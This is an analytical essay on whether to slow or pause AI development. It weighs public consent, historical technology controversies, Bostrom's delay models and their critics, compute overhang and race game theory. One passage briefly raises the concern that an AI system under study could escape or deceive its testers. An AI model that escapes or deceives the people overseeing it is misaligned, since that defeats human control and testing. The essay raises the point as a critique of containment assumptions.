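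Future people cannot vote. They would lose from a catastrophe that prevented them from existing, if that can count as a loss, and they might also lose from a delay in progress. A temporary pause would at least let later voters reconsider, but a permanent ban or a superintelligence that nobody could switch off might not.

### Opposition as evidence of harm

Even someone who thinks the public has no right to decide can learn something from what it dislikes. The premises are modest:

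1. People oppose harmful technologies more often than harmless ones.
2. Many people oppose the present pace of AI development.

Therefore AI development is more likely to be harmful than it would otherwise seem.

How much more likely depends on how well the public distinguishes the harmful from the harmless. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds of harm after learning of the opposition = odds before × (probability of opposition if harmful ÷ probability of opposition if harmless)

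Suppose you think a technology has a 10% chance of being seriously harmful, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the public opposes 80% of harmful technologies and 60% of harmless ones, its opposition multiplies the odds by 80/60 and raises the chance to about 13%. If the public opposes both kinds equally often, its opposition is no evidence of harm. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI.

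A large number of opponents is weaker evidence of harm when many of them have read the same alarming articles, because their opinions are not independent. People have better evidence about what they experience directly. A teacher can see whether her pupils have stopped learning to write, and an illustrator knows whether she has stopped getting commissions. Hardly anyone has comparable evidence about human extinction. So the argument that opposition is evidence of harm works best for everyday harms, while the argument from consent is strongest for catastrophic ones.

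### A veto, a reason or a demand for justification

People who say that public opposition should count may mean that a government must stop AI development whenever most people oppose it. This majority veto is much less extreme than giving each individual a veto, but it would still let a majority sacrifice a minority or act on a passing scare. A weaker view is that opposition is a strong reason to stop, which large enough benefits can outweigh. Almost anyone who supports democracy will accept this, but it lets a government say it has weighed the public's view and then carry on exactly as before.

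A third possibility is that opposition creates a demand for public justification. On this view, those who want to continue must explain to the people they put at risk, in terms those people can assess, why the risk is acceptable, and should not proceed with the dangerous part of the work until they have. The idea resembles the American philosopher John Rawls's account of legitimacy. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* explains, Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that officials should rely on reasons accessible to every citizen. Rawls was writing about governments, and AI companies are private, but some of their leaders expect to transform society as much as any government could, and governments decide whether to let them.

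Determined opponents might reject every explanation, which would turn the demand for justification into a veto after all. To prevent this, someone other than the developers and their opponents has to judge, by a deadline, whether the explanation is good enough.

### Four earlier disputes

#### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. Residents picketed Cambridge's city hall with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", Cambridge Day reports. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the magazine of a left-wing scientists' group whose members had raised the alarm. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

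The council also set up a review board. The city manager considered appointing supporters and opponents of the research along with some neutral citizens, but rejected the idea because he expected antagonism (letter from the City of Cambridge, 1976). He instead chose ordinary residents, including a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing ‘God’s Law’*). They agreed unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than the national ones. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported at the time that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, proposed a complete ban, which failed. In February 1977 the council adopted the board's rules unanimously, and even Vellucci voted for them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is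 Here to Stay*.

The residents who feared an outbreak seem to have been wrong, as the research has caused no known public health crisis in the fifty years since. They may also have worried about the wrong thing. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early work, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate ignored the danger of somebody misusing the technique on purpose.

It was still legitimate to heed them. The moratorium was short, the board listened to both sides, and the council followed the board's conclusion even though it disappointed the most alarmed. The restrictions did hamper some scientists. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes Harvard biologists borrowing laboratory space elsewhere and a Nobel laureate at MIT complaining that the city forbade experiments that national rules allowed. But the restrictions did less harm than their critics expected,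 and the rules later attracted business. When the biotechnology firm Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge partly because the political fight there was over, while neighbouring cities remained unpredictable. Another firm, Genetics Institute, gave up on neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules and seemed ready to ban the work. Today 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in Cambridge.

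AI companies might gain from settled rules in the same way. But Cambridge residents feared a leak from a nearby laboratory, so the city could protect them by controlling what happened within its own borders. A city or country that drove an AI company abroad would still be exposed to whatever that company built.

#### IVF in Britain

By 1969 Edwards had fertilised human eggs outside the body. Much of the press coverage was hostile, and many scientists and doctors were dismissive or opposed. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* recounts that in February 1971 Edwards and his colleague Patrick Steptoe applied for money to the Medical Research Council, which funds research on behalf of the British government. The council turned them down two months later. *Robert Edwards* calls the practical and psychological consequences over the next seven years profound.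 The first IVF baby was born in July 1978, and millions more have been born since.

The opponents were wrong about the value of the work, and experts made some of the worst mistakes. When Edwards showed pictures of human embryos at a congress in 1974, an eminent Cambridge professor insisted that they were all dead. It is also doubtful that this was popular opposition, since journalists, clergy and rival scientists are not a majority of the public. The research council that refused to fund Edwards was entitled to spend its money on something else, and it did not forbid him to continue. Still, infertile couples suffered from the delay, and nobody had given them a special say in the decision.

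Britain later handled the subject better. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock took evidence from the public and reported in 1984. A 1990 law then required fertility clinics to be licensed and barred scientists from keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days. People who thought embryo research was wrong got a public answer and a limit on the research, though not a ban.

#### Genetically modified crops in Europe

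European consumers turned against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new ones. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the Union had unduly delayed its decisions but did not settle whether the crops were safe. In 2015 the Union allowed its members to ban cultivation of the crops for reasons other than safety, such as agricultural policy, and more than half of them did.

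The public seems to have been mistaken about the health risks of genetically engineered crops. The American National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. But many Europeans also disliked the idea of a few corporations controlling the seed supply, and a safety review cannot refute that objection.

The 2015 law was a more legitimate way to heed public opposition to genetically modified crops than the moratorium. During the moratorium, governments that were supposed to judge applications on the evidence put off judging them. Since 2015, an elected government has been able to say openly that its voters do not want the crops, and voters who disagree can try to replace it. Farmers who wanted to plant the crops are a minority who lost out. European livestock still eat imported genetically modified soya,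 so Europe has restricted growing these crops much more than using them.

#### Germany's nuclear exit

After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 and large protests in Germany, the German parliament voted to close all the country's nuclear power stations. The last three reactors shut in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data on power plants to estimate what would have happened if the plants closed after the accident had kept running. They found that coal and imported electricity had mostly replaced the nuclear power. They estimated that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from burning more fossil fuel killed people.

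An earlier draft by Jarvis and colleagues, from 2019, put the phaseout's cost higher, at about $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported the death toll from that draft. The gap between the two cost estimates suggests that the exact cost depends a good deal on the model. It is clearer that the costs exceeded the benefits. According to Jarvis and colleagues, policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phaseout worthwhile.

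German opponents of nuclear power were probably wrong about which energy source was killing more people. The decision to phase out nuclear power was legitimate in the sense that an elected parliament made it openly after decades of argument. But it was poorly justified to the public, because voters heard far more about reactor accidents than about deaths from coal. By the time the last reactors closed, polls found that most Germans opposed the closure. A government that stops something because of public opposition needs to check occasionally whether that opposition has lasted.

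#### What the disputes imply for the three arguments

These disputes count against the evidential argument. People feared the wrong danger in Germany and perhaps in Cambridge, and the harms they expected from IVF and modified crops mostly did not occur. But these four cases are not a fair sample, because they are famous partly for loud opposition to technologies that turned out well. A proper test would also include technologies that people opposed and that did prove harmful. The cases give better support to the democratic argument. In Cambridge, the public's fears led to a fair hearing and workable rules, and the hearing was worthwhile even though the fears proved mistaken.

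### Considered opinion and citizens' assemblies

The members of the board in Cambridge had time to learn about the subject, which respondents to a poll do not. A poll records what people say when a stranger asks, perhaps about something they have never thought about. Considered opinion is what they think after they have heard the evidence, questioned experts and argued with people who disagree.

Researchers can measure the difference with a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. They survey a random sample and give its members balanced briefing papers. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and then answer the same survey again. A control group that does not deliberate helps show whether the discussions or the news changed people's minds. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and lasts longer, and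 its members write recommendations together.

In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to deliberate about AI chatbots in small online groups. In every country a majority thought that AI had had a positive impact. Most participants would also let chatbots behave like humans, or use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as people were informed.

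These participants sound much less hostile than respondents to recent polls, but that does not prove that deliberation makes people friendlier to AI. The exercise took place three years earlier and used different questions. Meta also sells AI products, and the exercise dealt with how chatbots should behave, so people who thought nobody should build the next generation of models had little opportunity to say so.

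A smaller exercise followed in November 2023, when governments met in England for the first international summit on AI safety. Connected by Data, a British organisation, recruited eleven members of the public at random to attend events alongside the summit and deliberate on what they heard. They recommended, among other things, a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members, and training for people whose work AI would change. In only a few days and with very little preparation, the group produced proposals that a government could act on. This is some evidence against the view that the subject is too technical for the public, although eleven people are too few to represent a country.

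Neither exercise asked its participants to choose between continuing and pausing after hearing the possible downsides of each. That question would be the most useful for the argument about slowing AI, and it suits a deliberative poll well. The organisers would have to let both critics and supporters of a pause check the briefing papers, and would need samples from poorer countries as well as rich ones.

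Even a well-run assembly could not consent on everyone else's behalf. Its members change their minds because of what they hear, but their neighbours hear none of it and may still oppose what the assembly recommends. In Cambridge, the board only advised. The elected council decided in public, so residents who still objected knew who was responsible.

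## What a delay would save and what it would cost

Whoever has the authority to slow AI, whether voters, a government or the companies, still has to judge whether doing so would be wise. The third premise of the argument for slowing AI is that a delay would do more good than harm. Supporters of delay point to a catastrophe that AGI might cause, and opponents point to people now dying whom AGI might save. Both sides are counting lives, so their numbers are comparable.

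### The two cases

The case for delay has three premises:

1. AGI or superintelligence might kill everyone, or do permanent damage on a similar scale.
2. Nobody could undo that.
3. More time would make it less likely, or at least show how likely it is.

Therefore it is worth waiting, as long as the wait does not cost too much.

During a delay, researchers could look for ways to make AI act as people intend, and governments could train inspectors and pass laws. Waiting also has option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, because a government could still go ahead a year later, while no one could undo human extinction if AI caused it.

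The case for speed has three premises too:

1. Many people die each year of diseases that AGI might cure.
2. During a delay they go on dying, and everyone else goes without the economic growth that AGI would bring.
3. A delay would not reduce the risk enough to make up for this.

Therefore nobody should delay AGI.

Death from cancer is also irreversible. A patient who dies during a pause gains nothing when it ends, so a pause preserves some options but removes others.

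Someone can believe both that AGI might kill everyone and that it might cure cancer. The disagreement is about how much a delay would improve safety.

### The break-even calculation

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which comes to roughly 60 million a year. Suppose that AGI, if it went well, would prevent all these deaths. A delay of *T* years would then cost 60 million × *T* lives. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a delay that lowered the chance of extinction by Δ*p* would save an expected 8.3 billion × Δ*p* lives. The gain equals the cost when

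Δ*p* = (60 million × *T*) ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0072 × *T*

The break-even risk reduction is how much a delay must lower the chance of catastrophe for its gains to equal its losses. It is about 0.7 percentage points for a one-year delay and 7 points for a ten-year delay. A ten-year delay that cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 10% would save 830 million expected lives and lose 600 million. If it cut the chance only to 15%, it would save 415 million and do more harm than good.

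A delay cannot remove more risk than there is to begin with. On these figures, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% cannot justify waiting more than about 17 months, even if the wait made AGI perfectly safe. At 10%, the limit is about 14 years.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Break-even fall in risk for a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AGI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year | 0.72 points |
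| AGI would prevent half of them | 0.36 points |
| AGI would prevent a tenth of them | 0.07 points |
| AGI would prevent all of them, but each person saved would gain 10 years, while extinction would cost each person 40 | 0.18 points |
| AGI would prevent all of them, and extinction would also rule out ten future lives for every person now alive | 0.07 points |

The 10-year gain in the fourth row is a guess that assumes AGI would cure the main diseases of old age without stopping ageing itself. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure for one disease would leave them exposed to others.

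Slow hospitals and long clinical trials weaken the case for speed less than the risk from AGI itself does. If a cure takes twenty years to reach everyone, delaying AGI by a year still pushes the whole process back by a year, which eventually leads to about as many extra deaths as if the cure reached everyone at once. But if there is a 20% chance that AGI would kill everyone, there is only an 80% chance that it would save the people who die during the delay, so the expected number of lives lost to a one-year delay falls from 60 million to 48 million.

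Lost growth adds to the harm of delay. Suppose lifespans stayed as they are, but AGI made life so much better that people would each give up a tenth of a year of life to have it a year sooner. A year's delay would then be equivalent to losing 830 million years of life. Extinction would lose 332 billion, at 40 years a person, so the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points to make up for the lost growth alone.

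The safety gained from a year of delay is harder to estimate than any of this. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting removes 1 percentage point, the second 0.9, the third 0.81, the fourth 0.73 and the fifth 0.66. Waiting is worthwhile for four years, though only just in the fourth. If research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, the first year removes 0.1 percentage points and even a short delay does more harm than good. Nobody has measured this rate, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the catastrophe has never happened. People who expect rivals to continue development during a pause will estimate a low rate.

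### How long the living should wait

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early warnings about superintelligence, surprised many readers with a 2026 paper in which he made a detailed case for building it fairly soon. He compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette as critics of AI companies often do, because everyone now alive will die anyway if nothing changes.

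He takes a person-affecting view, the moral view that only effects on people who exist, or will exist regardless of our choice, count. In his calculations this means people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they have an average of 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the age of the median person. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, since 1 ÷ 0.0007 is about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

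(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That figure is 1 − 40/1,400, so it depends only on the ratio between the two lifespans and contains no information about AI. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly better than 40 years for certain. If superintelligence would extend people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. In *AI #156 Part 2*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a serious error to apply the death rate of today's 20-year-olds to such a different world.

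#### Choosing a date

Launching now or never are not the only choices. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying of other causes. They should launch once the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. These are some of the resulting delays, from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

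| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is moderate. When progress is rapid, a short delay is enough, and when it is very slow, waiting is usually not worth the deaths that occur in the meantime.

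The best delay depends heavily on how people value years in the distant future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch immediately. If people discount the future by 3% a year, so that they care less about a year of life the later it comes, the best delay is 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch immediately. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and when Bostrom allows for this reluctance, the best delay becomes 4.4 years.

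Discounting makes such a difference because it shrinks the value of the added years of life. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth only about 33 years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during the wait. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. This makes little difference when choosing between launching now and never launching, but a large one when deciding whether to wait a few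 years. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, using 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years, or slightly less after allowing for the population growing older. With 3% discounting and a life twice as good afterwards, the same correction changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting more than two years. So even on a person-affecting view, the case for delay is considerably stronger than it appears in his tables.

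The best date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old will probably survive a ten-year wait for a safer system, but an 85-year-old probably won't. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours speed, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He doubts the objection that people who have reached seventy have already had a full life, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

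#### Pausing late and testing

Bostrom expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have an AGI to study but have not yet released it. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI becomes possible, by 25% over the following year, and slowly after that. It falls by nearly half in about the first 16 months. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they would do best to get there immediately and then pause for about 16 months.

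This supports a pause later but gives very little support to campaigners who want one today. But the rates are Bostrom's assumptions, and a different guess about when researchers learn most would change the advice. He also assumes that an AGI does no harm until its makers launch it. Damon Sasi, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that the paper's safety argument amounts to "just put it in a box". If a system under study could escape or deceive the people testing it, hurrying to build one would make the danger arrive sooner.

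Studying a finished system can also show how dangerous it is, which can give a delay a large option value. Imagine an AGI that is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 40% chance of killing everyone. Launching it at once would kill an expected 1.66 billion people. Suppose that a year of tests would reveal which kind it is, and that ten more years of work would make a dangerous one safe. If it were tested first, 60 million people would die during that year, and there would be a 50% chance that another 600 million would die during the repairs, for an expected total of 360 million deaths. Waiting eleven years whether or not the system was dangerous would mean 660 million deaths, so the tests would save an expected 300 million lives.

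Bostrom's tests are much less reliable. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a given test 20% of the time, so a few passes do not prove much. His decision-makers begin with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. Their rule is to launch after enough good results and keep waiting after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly. Information can therefore be a reason to launch sooner. But Bostrom stresses that it is worth nothing if the people in charge would launch whatever the results were.

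He does not recommend a policy. His models leave out future generations and assume people can simply choose when superintelligence arrives. He also thinks a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Objections to counting only the living

Mowshowitz objects mainly to the moral view behind the numbers, that only people now alive count. On that view, he argues, it would be right to make everyone infertile in exchange for one extra second of life each. He also doubts that many people hold this view, since hardly anyone spends much money on research into ageing. In a poll he cites, most respondents would accept less than a 1% risk of extinction. He admits that people might accept a higher risk if they really faced the choice, but he does not think it would be high.

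Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Bostrom's formula requires at least a 3% chance of success, so it would not have favoured a hopeless gamble. But it would have favoured a medieval king betting the world on an elixir with a 4% chance of working, and almost everyone born since would have had reason to be glad if he refused.

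Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that even if only living people matter, they want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they can understand. He adds, in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out what the patient wants. This raises the problem of consent again, since nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence.

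Bostrom replied that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible and complicated morality, so it is worth finding out what it implies. He agrees that concern for one's children is a reason to wait longer, but adds that people also love their parents, who have less time left. Working out the odds of the surgery helps whoever makes the decision, but does not settle who that should be.

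Bostrom is right that philosophers may explore a view they do not hold. Mowshowitz complains that the paper's tone made it easy to mistake that exploration for advice, and some readers did take it that way. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

Bostrom also argued in the discussion that governments come closer to serving only their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That seems true, but there is a lot of room between those extremes. Suppose people value humanity's future, beyond their own lives, as much as *F* extra years of life each. The highest risk worth accepting, if the choice is between now and never, is then

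*x* = (1,400 − 40) ÷ (1,400 + *F*)

When *F* is zero, the acceptable risk is 97%. If people care about the future as much as about their own 1,400 years, it falls to 49%, and if they care ten times as much, it falls to 9%. Someone who would accept no more than 1% must value the future at well over 100,000 years of her own life, or doubt that AI would give her 1,400 years. Most people are probably somewhere between indifference to the future and complete devotion to it, and in that range the acceptable risk could be almost anything.

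Several people in the LessWrong discussion objected that death is not the worst possible outcome, since a few people might use superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. If failure would be as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 49%, even if only people alive today count. Others asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine would be a reason to wait longer. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause grows from 6 to 18 years if ordinary death rates fall to the level he expects after superintelligence.

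An average can also hide how gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom notes that his figure for the chance of extinction could also be read as the expected share of people killed. On that reading, average life expectancy would rise even if superintelligence were certain to kill 96% of humanity, if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would consider that a good outcome for the 96%. People may accept a shared risk more readily than a plan to sacrifice most of them, but average life expectancy can be the same in both cases.

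### If future people count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes one of the best-known arguments for putting safety before speed. It begins by estimating how many possible lives would be lost by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If people could one day settle it, with ten billion living around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

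Despite this apparently overwhelming reason to hurry, Bostrom concludes that people who want as many good lives as possible should care about safety above all. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. To break even, a one-year delay would then need to reduce the risk by less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.72 percentage points if only people alive now are counted.

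The 2003 and 2026 papers are consistent. The earlier one already says that someone with a person-affecting view should balance safety against speed, since people now alive might die before the benefits arrive. The results differ because the 2003 paper counts it as good to create new happy people, while the 2026 paper counts only helping those who exist. The 2003 argument also requires that the value of extra lives keeps adding up however many there are, and that people do not discount the distant future much. Someone who rejects any of these assumptions has no reason to wait millions of years.

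Even a person who accepts all of them might not wait very long, because other things could destroy humanity in the meantime. Suppose that war, engineered disease and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that a safe superintelligence would end those dangers. Each year of delay then carries a 0.1% risk of losing the whole future, so it must make AI safer by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That requirement is far stricter than a ten-millionth of a point but about a seventh of the one that applies when only the living count, so the two moral views may disagree much less in practice than that tiny figure implies. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs AI against background dangers in this way. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish actors who value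 their own survival should accept more risk than that, which is worrying if a few ageing executives will decide.

Binder's result depends on how dangerous the world is without AGI, and on whether AGI would make it safer. If AGI made war more likely, for example, the background dangers would give no reason to hurry.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger greater wealth would justify. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant chance of extinction each year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops making people better off.

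Suppose, for illustration, that the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value the extra consumption more than avoiding that risk. That stops being true once they value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. If they value it at six times now, running the AI is still worthwhile, but the multiple rises as they get richer, because an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

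If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years and accept a chance of about 4%. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, and they can't learn much about life at fifty times today's consumption from surveys of people with ordinary incomes.

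According to Bostrom, the planner will accept far more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. A rich person may gain little from a second car but a lot from another healthy decade. So the case for speed is much stronger if AGI would cure ageing than if it would mainly make people richer.

Jones's basic model can't show whether a pause would be worthwhile, because nothing in it makes AI safer over time. In his model the danger recurs every year the AI runs, whereas in Bostrom's models it occurs once, at launch. If the danger does recur, surviving the first year with AGI doesn't guarantee another 1,400, and the long lifespans behind Bostrom's 97% would need a separate argument.

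## Whether a pause would backfire

The calculations about delay assume that AI becomes safer while everyone waits. Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous can still oppose a pause if she expects it to make the danger worse. Progress might leap ahead when the pause ends, or careful developers might stop while careless ones continue. Enforcing a pause might also give a government or a few companies too much power.

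How serious these worries are depends on who pauses. A company can pause voluntarily, without enforcement, but its rivals carry on. A government can stop every company on its territory, but not those abroad. An international agreement could bind every serious competitor, but it would need inspectors and could leave most of the world's AI chips idle and ready for a restart.

### A jump when the pause ends

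A compute overhang is computing power that accumulates during a pause and permits a sudden jump in capability when it ends. It would build up like this:

1. Governments forbid larger training runs, but factories keep making better chips.
2. AI companies keep buying the chips, and use them to serve customers or leave them idle.
3. Researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation.
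4. The ban ends, and the companies put all those chips into training at once.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that AI companies' computing power doubles every six months. After a two-year pause, they would have 16 times as much. Better algorithms, at the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, would also make each chip 9 times as effective. The first big training run after the pause could then use the equivalent of 144 times as much computing power as the last one before it.

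Even so, no model would arrive sooner than if nobody had paused, because at worst the companies would return to the old trend. But if they did so within six months of the end of a two-year pause, they would make 30 months of progress in that time, five times the usual pace, and everyone else would have much less time to notice problems and adapt. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that the outcome would fall somewhere between catching up like this and merely resuming at the old rate, but leaves open where.

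*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looks for similar jumps elsewhere and finds no clear case. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog gives a good reason not to rely on that result. Most technologies stop improving when people stop working on them, but AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

It is also unclear how harmful a jump would be. Gan separates the danger of creating a more capable model, which depends on the size of the step, from the danger of keeping a model in use, which adds up month by month. In Gan's model, a quick climb to a given level of capability is no more dangerous than a slow one, provided researchers know as much about safety when they make the climb. People who fear an overhang doubt they would, because they expect researchers to learn a lot from each model before building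 the next, and a jump would leave no time for that.

Extra chips could even help with safety. In Gan's example, a company that waits a year has four times the computing power, so it can follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half. It could use the freed chips for safety research, though a company in a race would have little reason to do so unless a regulator required it.

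The size of the overhang depends on what the pause stops. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would remove the factor of 16 in the example above and leave the factor of 9. Stopping progress in algorithms is harder. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the Plan A scenario, warns in *How to pace the US frontier* that even if companies had to use every chip to serve customers, their staff could keep making models more efficient. The companies might also prepare training data to use after the pause.

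A gradual restart would spread out the jump. Suppose that after the two years, the signatories let the maximum size of a training run double every three months, while the stock of chips keeps doubling every six. The limit would catch up with the hardware after another two years.

A gradual restart is possible only while the agreement holds. If it collapses, AI Futures Project expects the unused computing power to act as "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff. Plan A, set out in the group's *AI 2040*, therefore makes the build-up reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or America could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Either method would remove the unused computing power just when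 it became dangerous, but each government would have to give its main rival the power to destroy some of its most valuable property, and it is hard to imagine either one agreeing to that soon.

A pause by one company causes no such jump for the world, because its competitors keep advancing AI capabilities. A country that pauses alone would have spare chips to help it restart quickly if a rival caught up. The overhang objection therefore applies mainly to long international agreements.

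### If others do not stop

The most common objection to slowing AI in America is that China would not slow down too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited a plan announced by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

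Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, makes the worry more precise. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives these payoffs for two countries, A and B, with A's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers here are only illustrative. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over what follows is worth 4, which they split equally unless one races alone and gets all of it. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that races alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

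Country A does better by racing whether B pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or races (1.0 instead of 0.6). The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. Trust doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because even a country that is certain its rival will pause does better by racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence is a different game, in which racing alone is so dangerous that nobody would want to do it:

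| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has the unequal payoffs the other way round, but only this order fits their description of the game.) Each side now prefers to stop if the other stops, and to race if the other races. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will stop. Its expected payoffs are:

stopping: 10*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*

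racing: 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

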